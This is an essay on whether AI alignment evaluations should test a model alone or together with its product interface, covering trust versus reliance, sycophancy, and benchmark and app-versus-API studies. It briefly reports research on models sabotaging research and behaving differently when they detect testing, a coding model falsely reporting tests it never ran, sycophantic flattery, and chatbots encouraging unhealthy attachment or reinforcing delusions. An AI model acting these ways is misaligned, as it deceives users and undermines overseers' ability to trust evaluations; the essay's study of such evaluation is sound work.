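# Whether alignment evaluations should test the model together with its product interface

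## Models, products and what an alignment evaluation tests

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as its developers, its users or society intend, for example by telling the truth, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Most of these evaluations score text. But people use the model through a product, which adds waiting times, a typing indicator and perhaps a voice, a face and a memory of earlier conversations. Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should cover those additions. Some would test the model by itself, some would test the model and its interface together, with real users, and others would test each level separately without combining the results.

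A man might ask a chatbot whether a cracked tooth can wait until he returns from a two-week holiday, and the model might answer in forty words that it can, provided it doesn't hurt. One product displays the answer immediately as plain text. Another shows a character named Nora, with a drawn face and three moving dots, who reads the same words aloud after nine seconds. A dentist grading the reply from a transcript would give the same grade in both cases, because the transcripts are identical. Neither the transcript nor the grade would show whether the man was more likely to get on the plane after hearing the advice from Nora.

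Whether that is a gap in the test depends on what the grade is for.

### What the tests do

In the most common design, testers write a fixed set of prompts, run each one through the model, and score the outputs against an answer key or a list of criteria. The grader may be a person, a program or a second model. A test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) might put a false opinion into each prompt and count how often the model agrees with it. TruthfulQA, which scores truthfulness, and IFEval, which scores compliance with instructions, are well-known benchmarks of this type.

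More elaborate tests simulate a whole conversation or a working environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes one that tests whether models sabotage research. The model works on tasks in a simulated internal deployment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. To check that the simulation was realistic, the institute compared its transcripts with records of its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and tested whether models could distinguish the two. Realism matters here because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The simulation doesn't include what a person would see on a screen, because no person takes part. Fixed prompts and simulated conversations are both model-only evaluations, because they score a model's outputs without real users or the product's interface.

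Companies and regulators base major deployment decisions on risk assessments, of which evaluations are a central part, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. An evaluation score shows how highly graders rated a model's outputs on a given set of inputs, but people usually want to know whether the assistant is safe for the public to use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) says that the field routinely treats such scores as evidence that the assistant is safe. That inference requires either assuming that the rest of the product makes no difference or testing the rest of the product too.

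### Where the model stops

The model is the trained network, which turns an input into an output. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that existing definitions were often vague about what belongs to the model. They propose counting only the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. Under their working criteria, an element is part of the model if it is necessary for producing outputs, training sets its values, and those values usually stay fixed after release. The network's weights meet these criteria, but the system prompt does not. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, and it can change the answers a great deal. The criteria also exclude a library of documents that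 the product searches for passages to add to the input, a technique known as retrieval.

Users interact with a product, which combines the model with instructions, memory, tools and an interface. Policy documents mostly call this an "AI system". In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for example, the ChatGPT app is the system and GPT-4 is the model inside it. Under Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, a model likewise becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

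The interface is the part of the product that the user sees, hears and operates. Scaffolding is the wider term, for everything a product puts around the model, so it takes in the interface and also the instructions, memory, retrieval and tools that work out of the user's sight. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the word in this sense when they write deployed behaviour as a function of model, scaffolding and context. (The AI Security Institute's case study uses it for the test apparatus, which is something else.)

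These distinctions have already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of an app named AlienChat over obscene material that the app had produced. The court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model, reasoning that components of the system had elicited the behaviour.

The standard definition of an AI system, used by Casper and colleagues, is one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that the same wording in the *International AI Safety Report* includes the interface but leaves out the user, although unsafe behaviour can arise from the interaction between the two. The objection seems right for a case like Nora's, because her face and her nine seconds have no effect until somebody is watching. A combined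 evaluation, which tests the model and its interface together, therefore needs people using the product as well as a copy of the screen.

### Cues that leave the words alone, and features that don't

Nora's dots, her face and her added wait are display-only cues. They change what the user perceives without changing the model's input or its words. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) describes several that are now common in chat products: artificial "thinking" delays, text that streams in as if someone were speaking it, blinking dots, and spinners. The warning that an assistant can make mistakes is also a display-only cue, though it is meant to lower trust. In January 2026, Cheng and Murthy found Claude's version beneath the text box, in the smallest type on the page.

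A context-changing feature also alters what the model receives. Suppose the product has stored a note from March that the man is frightened of dentists, and adds it to his question about the tooth. The model may now write a gentler answer, or a worse one. Similarly, if the company's product instructions tell the model "you are Nora, a warm and reassuring friend", its forty-word answer will probably change.

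To check whether two versions of a product differ only in their display, an evaluator can save the exact input that reaches the network in each version and compare them. If the inputs match, only the display differs. The replies may still differ, because most products generate them with some randomness. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of a delay or a displayed face therefore saves one reply and shows it to every participant.

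Many features can change both the display and the model's reply. Voice is the hardest to classify. If the product only converts finished text into speech, the voice is a display-only cue. But a voice mode often also transcribes the user's speech, sometimes wrongly, or instructs the model to be brief because people don't want to listen to a bulleted list, and some models take in the sound itself. The user then hears different words as well as a voice, and either could explain an increase in trust. A timer that holds back a finished reply changes only the display, whereas a model that spends nine seconds on hidden reasoning may well give a different answer, though the two waits can look identical on the screen. A notice that the product has remembered something can also affect the user, whether or not the stored note ever affects a reply.

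Human likeness in general can also come from either the model or the interface. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) sort the cues for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human, into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones. An avatar is a perceptual cue and is part of the interface. The word "I" and hedges such as "maybe" are linguistic cues, which a transcript preserves. Signs of deliberation can come from either source, because the model can write "let me think" and the interface can show a spinner. A model-only evaluation can detect the phrase but not the spinner.

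A "display-only" cue, such as a row of dots, doesn't affect the model within a single reply, but over a long conversation it can change what the model writes by changing what the user writes. If the man finds Nora sympathetic and tells her more than he would have typed into a plain box, the model's next input is different. One old explanation for why the dots might affect him is the thesis that people automatically apply social rules to computers, known as "computers are social actors", or CASA.

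### Trust and reliance

If an interface can change how people respond to the same words, evaluators need to specify which change they are testing for. Trust is a user's belief or feeling that the system can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as following its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice and warns that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

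Trust and reliance can differ because people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload, avoid a risk or find out what it can do, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the difficulty of a task changes how much people rely on a system without changing how much they trust it. A man whose flight leaves at six in the morning, when every dental practice is shut, may act on an answer he only half believes. Someone else may find Nora delightful but still call the dentist instead of relying on its answer.

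Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates, with the bar read as "given that":

overreliance = P(user follows | system wrong)

underreliance = P(user rejects | system right)

Some studies report the complements of underreliance and overreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports the share of correct advice that people follow and the share of incorrect advice that they override. Subtracting these shares from one gives underreliance and overreliance, respectively.

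An invented example shows why a test needs both rates. Users answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. They see the same system answers either in plain text or from Nora, then rate their trust from 1 to 7. The last two rows show alternative results for the Nora version.

| Version | Trust rating | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct final decisions |
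|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.1 | 72 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 82 |
| Nora, outcome A | 5.3 | 72 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 82 |
| Nora, outcome B | 4.1 | 76 | 14 | 5% | 70% | 82 |

In outcome A, trust rises by more than a point but nobody behaves differently. A study that used only the questionnaire would report a real effect on trust without showing that decisions were unchanged. In outcome B, the questionnaire shows no change while overreliance rises from 50% to 70%. The number of correct decisions doesn't reveal this either, because users gain four correct decisions by accepting more good advice and lose four by accepting more bad advice. This exchange is harmless only if rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice are about equally serious mistakes, which is often not the case for decisions about teeth or medicines.

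Published figures for overreliance need careful reading because researchers use different denominators. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list takes the cases in which a user had the right answer, saw the system's advice and switched to a wrong one, and divides them by all the cases in which user and system initially disagreed. This isolates the influence of the advice better than the simple rate does, but it requires every participant to give an answer before seeing the advice. That works for a yes-or-no task in a laboratory but rather poorly for a chatbot, since people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet.

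A company also can't read these rates directly off its chat logs, which record what users say next but show little of their private beliefs or later decisions (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). The log for the man with the cracked tooth ends when he types "thanks", so it doesn't show what he believed or did afterward.

The rates do make it possible to state what each kind of test measures. The chance that a user acts on a wrong answer is a product of two terms:

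P(system wrong and user follows) = P(system wrong) × P(user follows | system wrong)

A model-only evaluation estimates the first term. Within a single reply, a display-only cue can change only the second term. In outcome B, it raises the total from 10 bad decisions per hundred questions to 14 without changing the answers. A context-changing feature can change both terms, and in opposite directions. Suppose a memory feature cuts the system's errors from 20 to 15 per hundred questions but also makes users so comfortable that they follow 80% of the remaining errors, up from 50%. Every test of the model's answers would show an improvement, but the number of wrong answers that people act on would rise from 10 to 12 per hundred questions.

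## The case for testing the model alone

Someone can accept that harm depends both on wrong answers and on users who follow them, and still think alignment evaluations should measure only the wrong answers. Developers train the model, and every product that uses it inherits the result. Whether people follow an answer also depends on the interface, which a company can redesign within days, and on the users, who differ from one country to the next. On this view, somebody should certainly test whether people follow wrong answers, but not as part of an alignment evaluation.

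### Dispositions that travel with the model

A model that tends to deceive or flatter will bring that tendency into every product built on it. A bank's help desk, a tutoring app and Nora may all run on the same model, so one test of that model could expose a fault in all three. Some faults hardly depend on the interface. A coding model that reports passing tests it never ran has deceived its user, whether the report appears in a terminal or comes from an animated character.

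Research on sycophancy supports the idea that training puts such tendencies in place. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues tested 13 saved versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to released assistants. Every base model already shifted its answers toward a claim in the prompt, and ranked sources in the same order as the assistants later trained from it. Base models largely didn't drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version did after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

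Differences between finished assistants also seem to come from training. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play a user who grows steadily more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. It tested eight models from four companies this way and scored each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment). Models from the same company scored alike whatever their size, with OpenAI's two averaging 0.39 and 0.40 and Google's 0.80 and 0.82. When the simulated user began handing over decisions, one of xAI's Grok models replied, "I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments," and an evaluator can fault that reply without seeing the interface.

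But a model's tendencies can be much stronger in some conversations than in others. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tend to agree with users more when the input contains any information about the user, such as a stored memory profile. *SyPS* (2026) adds that sycophancy depends on social cues in the prompt, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation, so a test with one neutral prompt may underestimate the risk. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports that the scaffolding around AI agents also increases sycophancy. The experiments included pressing a model to reverse its verdict on whether a hotel review was honest.

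A single sycophancy score therefore doesn't travel with the model. What travels is a set of rates, one for each kind of context, and each product mixes the contexts in its own proportions:

rate in a product = sum over contexts of (share of conversations in that context × model's rate in that context)

In this invented example, two models differ in how much a stored user profile affects them.

| Model | Sycophancy without a profile | Sycophancy with a profile | Product where 20% of conversations use profiles | Product where 90% do |
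|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Y | 15% | 20% | 16% | 19.5% |

A test with an empty memory would favour X, which would be right for the first product but wrong for the second.

However, testers can reproduce the example without a user or a screen by putting stored profiles, company instructions and anxious messages into the model's input and measuring how often it flatters in each case. The portability argument therefore still holds as a claim about models, provided the test covers the contexts that real products create. Evaluators would still need real conversations to learn how common each context is, since people may confide more in Nora than in a plain text box. The rates also don't measure how often the flattery persuades anyone.

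### Repeating and comparing

Anyone with access to a fixed test can also run it on each new model and compare the results. A chat company may change its interface every week, and two businesses that license the same model may give it different names, voices and waiting times. A study with real users is expensive, and the product it describes may no longer exist when the results appear. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, published all 800 of their conversations and code that reproduces every number in the paper with a single command.

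Testing a model without its interface still doesn't guarantee a stable measurement. Singh and colleagues tested eight models from four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and used two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, to score every reply. Claude gave the lowest score to 52.4% of replies, and GPT-5.2 to 8.9%. The worst model reinforced attachment 7.1 times as much as the best by Claude's scores, but only 2.4 times as much by GPT-5.2's. The researchers also made 24 comparisons to check whether a particular kind of pressure raised the matching score in a particular model, and the result depended on the judge in 10 of them. However, the judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. The ranking is therefore much stronger evidence than the size of the gaps between models. No people rated the conversations, so there is no human standard for choosing between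 the judges.

Reusing only part of a benchmark can also weaken a comparison. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) takes 13 definitions of human-like behaviour from AnthroBench, an existing benchmark, but uses three different judge models to apply them to new conversations. Its scores are therefore not on the same scale as AnthroBench's. To compare models properly, testers have to use the same judges and simulated user as well as the same questions.

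Evaluators could also hold the interface constant. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who deny that model scores are enough to judge a deployed product, propose comparing models under fixed scaffolding. A standard interface would make results with users more comparable, though few customers might use it. Comparability is a good reason to keep model-only tests, but a ranking of models is not evidence about users. *CompanionBench* (2026), a text-based test of emotional companionship covering 28 models, makes this limit explicit. It is meant for comparative research rather than certification, and its ethics statement says that a high score is "no safety warrant".

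### Tracing a failure to its cause

Suppose Nora's users follow more wrong answers than the users of a rival's plain-text assistant. The cause might be Nora's face, the nine-second wait, a more confident model or a more trusting group of customers. A developer who has to decide whether to retrain the model needs to know which. If the developer gives both models the same inputs and compares their answers, the face, the wait and the customers can't affect the result.

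Testing a model together with its interface can make it hard to tell what caused a result. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o. One version had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, varying response speeds, informal language and replies of uneven length. It was rated 0.20 points more humanlike than a plain version on a five-point scale. Because these features were combined, the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the response speeds, the name or the informal language.

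The results also depended on who took part. In exploratory comparisons with about 100 people per version in each country, human-like design raised reported trust among Brazilian participants, while the package of design features lowered it among Japanese participants. Two teams testing the same product, one in Brazil and one in Japan, could therefore report opposite effects.

Experimenters can separate the effects of different causes by varying each one independently. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this in part, varying both the design package and how warm and sociable the chatbot's conversation was. Sociable conversation alone raised human likeness by 0.18 points, and both changes together raised it by 0.39, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A larger experiment could separate the effect of the delay from that of the name in the same way.

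The attribution argument therefore supports testing the model first and adding features one at a time, but it doesn't justify stopping after the model-only test. If people act on the same wrong answers more often when they come from Nora, a model-only test can't find the cause, because the problem doesn't appear in its results.

### Who is responsible for a delay

A company decided to add Nora's nine-second wait. Retraining the network wouldn't remove the wait, because it comes from a timer that an engineer could delete in an afternoon. If the wait misleads people into thinking that Nora is deliberating, it resembles misleading packaging, which is a matter for consumer protection. Calling it misalignment would blame the model for the company's decision and might stretch the term to cover any bad decision about software.

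This is right as a claim about the model. The same network produced the same words, so a finding that the timer misleads people is no reason to lower the network's score.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, defends a related but more modest position in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). The essay, published in his newsletter *Jural Networks*, replies to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety interventions belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it. In his view, choosing between them takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful.

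That supports training a sycophantic model to be less sycophantic, and it equally supports deleting Nora's timer. But O'Keefe's claim is about where to intervene, and evaluators can measure the result somewhere else. For example, a developer might train a model to state its doubts more plainly, then need to test it with real users to find out whether they take notice of those doubts.

Responsibility is also harder to divide when harm depends on both the model and the interface. In the earlier example, Nora's users acted on 14 wrong answers per hundred questions. The company could reduce that to 10 by switching to plain text, or by keeping Nora and reducing the model's errors from 20 to about 14, since users would still follow 70% of them. These figures don't determine which repair the company owes its customers, and a company that both trains the model and designs the app could make either.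 Treating the delay as a consumer protection issue may settle who has the authority to order a change, but someone still has to test the delay with users to measure its effect.

### How much of the human likeness is in the words

The case for testing the model alone would be stronger if the cues that make people treat a chatbot as human were mostly in its wording. A transcript would then preserve most of those cues, and the interface would add little.

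Wording has large effects. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people each complete 18 exchanges with a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0. The researchers used instructions to the model to set the chatbot's traits at a minimal, medium or maximal level. They varied warmth and competence for 58 participants, and affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (grasping the user's point of view) for the other 57. Each person discussed one assigned topic: biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

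The table gives the estimated change in two of those ratings when a trait rose from minimal to maximal.

| Trait | Human likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant change | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Most of the gains came from raising the chatbot's friendliness from minimal to medium. People also rated the chatbot as more human when discussing relationships or healthy living than when discussing history or biology, but they didn't trust it more. Kadambi and colleagues suggest that warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human, though they found no statistically significant interaction between the two traits.

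The study shows that wording can change trust by more than two points even when the screen stays the same. It can't show that wording matters more than the interface, because everyone used the same chat page. The researchers measured trust with a single question. They didn't measure whether people followed the advice or whether it was accurate, so some of the distrust of the low-competence chatbot may have been deserved. The participants were also young, with an average age of about 21. Since the chatbots' traits came from instructions, a test of the bare model would miss them. Evaluators would need to run the model with the product's own instructions to get the words that users read.

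AnthroBench, the benchmark that *Beyond Small Talk* borrowed from, measures such wording automatically. It is described in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) and covers 14 behaviours, including expressions of empathy and claims to have feelings, a body or a personal history. A simulated user holds 960 five-turn conversations with each model. Three judge models check for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counts if at least two of them detect it. A word count measures the last one, the use of "I" and similar pronouns. For nine of the 14, at least half of the cases first appeared after the opening turn, so single-prompt tests would have missed those cases.

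The researchers then checked whether the scores matched people's perceptions. They had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many or few of the behaviours. On a five-point scale of human likeness, the version instructed to show many averaged 4.00 and the other averaged 3.25. Participants also wrote a short description of the chatbot, and the researchers used a language model to estimate how much better a human pronoun would fit the description than a non-human one. The median ratio was about four to one for the version instructed to show many of the behaviours and three to one for the other.

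This is good evidence that a large difference in AnthroBench scores corresponds to a difference in how human a chatbot seems. But Ibrahim and colleagues compared two deliberately extreme versions of one model, so the result is weaker evidence about small differences between competing models. They didn't measure trust or reliance, and they tested only the content of text, not voice.

In an earlier part of their research, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries to explain in their own words what makes a chatbot seem human, and people mentioned more than its wording. The flow of conversation came up in 32.1% of answers and understanding of the user's perspective in 24.4%. Response speed, which an ordinary transcript doesn't record, came third at 22.5%. Their later experiment doesn't show that words are the stronger cue either. The design package had an effect of 0.20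 points and sociable conversation had an effect of 0.18, although the package's slang and emojis would appear in a transcript.

Seeming human did not reliably produce trust either. In a game where participants could entrust points to the chatbot, they gave almost the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least. The chats were short and covered everyday subjects such as food, so the result may not hold for someone asking about a dental problem.

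The direction of an effect can also depend on whether people read a conversation or take part in it. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) generated 2,240 conversations in which chatbots did things such as validate users, claim emotions or profess a personal bond, and showed them to 628 people in the United States and then to 3,646 people across four countries. In both studies, readers liked these chatbots less than neutral ones and had less confidence in them. Participants in Kadambi and colleagues' study, who were having the conversations themselves, trusted a warm chatbot more. Part of the difference may be that warmth isn't the same as a declared bond. But people who grade transcripts, like CompanionSim's readers, are judging conversations they didn't take part in, and may dislike a sentence that would have won over the person it was addressed to.

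## The case for testing the model with its interface

A fault can travel with a model into every product and still do more damage in one product than in another. Vishwarupe and colleagues rest their case for wider testing on that possibility. In their paper of May 2026, they write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding and C is the context of use, such as who the users are, what they are trying to do and who checks the result. A benchmark score is evidence about M. It can't settle what B will be, they argue, because S and C can still change.

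### The same weights in two clinics

The paper illustrates the point with a patient who takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and asks GPT-4o whether it is safe to add a potassium supplement that a doctor mentioned. In a plain chatbot, the model warns the patient not to start potassium without the doctor's explicit agreement, explains that lisinopril makes the body hold on to potassium, and offers a more precise answer if the patient shares a recent blood report. In a product that instructs the model to help users check its answers, it replies that the combination can be safe in some cases and rates its confidence as moderate. It also lists its assumptions, such as healthy kidneys, names a blood test the patient could ask for, and describes when its advice would be wrong.

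Suppose two clinics adopt different products built on the same model weights. Any rule that predicted a product's behaviour from the model alone would predict the same behaviour in both clinics. The behaviour differs, so no such rule works. In statistical terms, a product's behaviour is non-identifiable from the model alone, meaning that the same evidence about the model fits more than one behaviour.

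GPT-4o is an awkward example. In the paper's own blinded test of 180 transcripts, instructions of this kind did not change GPT-4o's score for helping users verify answers, but they raised Claude Opus 4.7's score to the maximum. The argument still holds, because it needs only one pair of deployments that behave differently. But it also proves rather little, because those two deployments might differ only slightly. If f hardly changed from product to product, a benchmark score would still be an excellent guide to B.

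There is also an ambiguity in "behaviour". If B means the words that a product produces, Nora's face and nine-second wait fall outside the argument altogether, since they leave the words alone. They come into it only if B includes what the user does next. It helps to split f into two steps:

words = g(model, everything the product feeds into the model)

user's response = h(words, display, user)

A model-only test measures g. It gives Nora and the plain-text version the same grade, so the argument holds by construction for display-only cues. But only an experiment with people can show whether a cue affects the user at all.

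### What sixteen benchmarks score

Vishwarupe and colleagues also audited 16 existing benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, IFEval and SafetyBench, to see which of eight dimensions of interaction they measure. Two outside coders scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on each dimension. In the main audit of 11 benchmarks, they had to support every score above zero with a quotation. The counts below combine the main audit with its five-benchmark extension.

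| What the benchmark scores | Benchmarks above zero (of 16) | Benchmarks with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying what the user wants | 6 | 1 |
| Letting the user steer or inspect the process | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user verify the output | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 7 | 4 |
| Establishing a shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
| Who does the work of correcting misunderstandings | 2 | 1 |
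| Adapting to the individual user | 2 | 1 |
| Realistic workflow and oversight | 11 | 1 |

No benchmark scored more than 8 out of 16 points. Realistic prompts didn't raise scores much. WildBench draws its 1,024 tasks from over a million real conversations, but it grades a single reply to each task against a checklist, and it scored 2 points.

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. The paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, a measure that discounts lucky agreement:

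kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Because so many scores were zero, the coders would have agreed on about half of them by chance. Their kappa of 0.87 is high, so they applied the rubric in nearly the same way, but kappa doesn't measure whether the rubric covers the right things. Vishwarupe and colleagues took the rubric from research on human-computer interaction, and they accept that a rubric from another part of machine learning would have produced a different audit.

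The finding that all 16 benchmarks scored zero for verification depends partly on a judgement call. One coder gave HELM, a broad suite of language model tests, a point for measuring explanations. The other gave it none, reasoning that those measurements serve researchers rather than users, and the lower score stood under the rule for settling disputes. If HELM had received the point, the other 15 benchmarks would still have scored zero.

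A bigger limitation is that none of the eight dimensions covers interface features such as delay, voice or a face, so a benchmark could get full marks without showing anyone an interface. The audit is therefore good evidence that benchmarks neglect conversation and checking, but much weaker evidence that they neglect the interface.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the tests companies already run on whole products, such as tracking usage and giving different versions to different users, mostly record clicks, speed, completed tasks and whether people come back, which are the operator's goals. Such tests would show the company if Nora's face brought more users back each week, but not whether those users could tell a good answer from a bad one.

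### Supplying the context to the model

When a product feature changes the model's input, a tester can reproduce the model's responses without the product by supplying the same input. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) is a large test of this type. It put 18 chatbots through simulated conversations with a teenager on subjects such as self-harm, unsafe medical advice and unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. Half of the 32,555 conversations had no system prompt, and the other half had one derived from OpenAI's principles for under-18s. That prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to prioritise the teenager's safety. The scenarios, the simulated teenager and the other settings stayed the same.

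This is a good reply to Vishwarupe and colleagues as far as the words are concerned, but it assumes that the tester knows what the product feeds into the model, and an outsider usually doesn't. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much this matters. They sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven systems in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps and to the closest matching models through an API, which lets software send text to a model without the app. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search. They also converted the app replies to plain text before grading, so their results concern the product's hidden workings rather than anything on the screen, although the paper calls the app "the interface".

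On average, the apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower than the APIs, but some gaps were much larger. One sycophancy benchmark uses posts by people asking whether they behaved badly. It pairs each post with a version that reverses who was in the wrong, and counts how often a model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the app than through the API.

The ranking of the systems also changed, which matters because models are often tested alone in order to compare them. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between API and app rankings averaged 0.52. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which every system scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a harder knowledge test with scores from about 12% to 63%. A model-only ranking seems to carry over to the apps when the systems' scores are far apart, but to be almost no use when they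 are close.

Wang and colleagues then tried to supply the missing context by adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts for five of the systems. This made the API's answers vary from run to run about as much as the app's did, but the average absolute gap in scores barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a modest effect in one of eight tests.

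The failure doesn't rule out supplying the context, because the copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that each app and API ran the same version of the model. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could log the exact input and replay it, but an outside evaluator who wants to know what users read may have to test the app itself.

A model's correct answers can take different forms in different interfaces. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT app with the API on 401 questions about social bias and safety. On the safety questions, with web search off, 39.1% of the API's replies contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the app's. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in both the app's and the API's answers. A benchmark that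 scores only the chosen option misses these differences, although a user would need the explanation and the sources to check the answer.

Replaying the input still doesn't reveal h, the user's response. If a stored note makes the model's advice gentler, a tester can reproduce that advice without learning whether the man then phones a dentist.

### One interface does not identify another

The non-identifiability argument also limits what its proponents can conclude from testing M inside a product. If a score for M can't determine B, neither can a score for M inside one particular product. A study of Nora on a phone in Brazil gives the value of f for that combination, but the argument provides no basis for extending the result to a plain-text version or to users in Japan.

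Four waiting times, three faces, a voice that is on or off and a memory that is on or off make 48 products from a single model. Nobody will run 48 trials with real users every time a company updates the model, so evaluators have to assume that some differences are harmless. A defender of model-only testing can then ask to make the same kind of assumption. The two sides would then disagree about which differences are large enough to matter, which is a question for experiments.

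There also seems to be no standard correction for turning a model's score into a product's. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions over 20 exchanges, in 56 conversations with two OpenAI models. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more in the app. The exact ratios are uncertain because each combination of model and access route had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. But a correction that lowered ChatGPT-4o's API score to match the app would have made ChatGPT-5's score less accurate.

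The model can change as well. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for the ChatGPT-5 API with an earlier benchmark's results from August, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin, under the same model name. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* finds that public documentation doesn't consistently connect the version a company evaluated with the version it serves. Such changes weaken the claim that model-only tests are repeatable, but they affect combined tests just as much, since those tests include the same model.

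Vishwarupe and colleagues respond by limiting the claims each test can support. They distinguish evidence about the model, single responses, interactions and deployments, and want every claim to name its level. "Model M is aligned" would become "model M, with scaffolding S in context C, scored X on dimension D", as one line in a longer alignment profile. *Operational Alignment*, which concerns models that make consequential decisions, takes a similar approach. It keeps the facts relevant to a rule constant, varies one realistic feature of the deployment at a time, and reports whether the model followed the rule in each named configuration instead of giving an overall score.

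This discipline is sensible and applies to both camps, but part of it seems wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that evidence from a lower level gives only an upper bound for claims at higher levels. If they mean that a product can't behave better than its model did in the test, there are counterexamples, because scaffolding can improve a model's behaviour as well as worsen it. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, ChatGPT-4o referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

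A company that states which level its evidence covers still has to decide which tests to run. It could report excellent evidence about its model, correctly state that it has no evidence about users, and release Nora anyway.

### Harms that build up over months

A ten-minute test of the model with its interface could still miss harms that develop over months. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass an ordinary safety test, yet the system could gradually change how the student makes decisions and how much the student depends on it. The paper calls this an interaction harm because it comes from repeated exchanges rather than any one output.

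They argue that time matters because slight biases can add up, attachment can grow through a long run of sympathetic replies, and some behaviours appear only after several turns. Cumulative harms can be hard to detect. Suppose, for example, that each conversation with Nora makes a user half a percentage point less likely to phone a dentist about the next problem. A trial with 200 people and one conversation each would almost certainly miss this effect. After 60 conversations, the drop would be 30 percentage points if the effects added up. They might instead fade between conversations, and only a study that follows people for long enough could show which happens.

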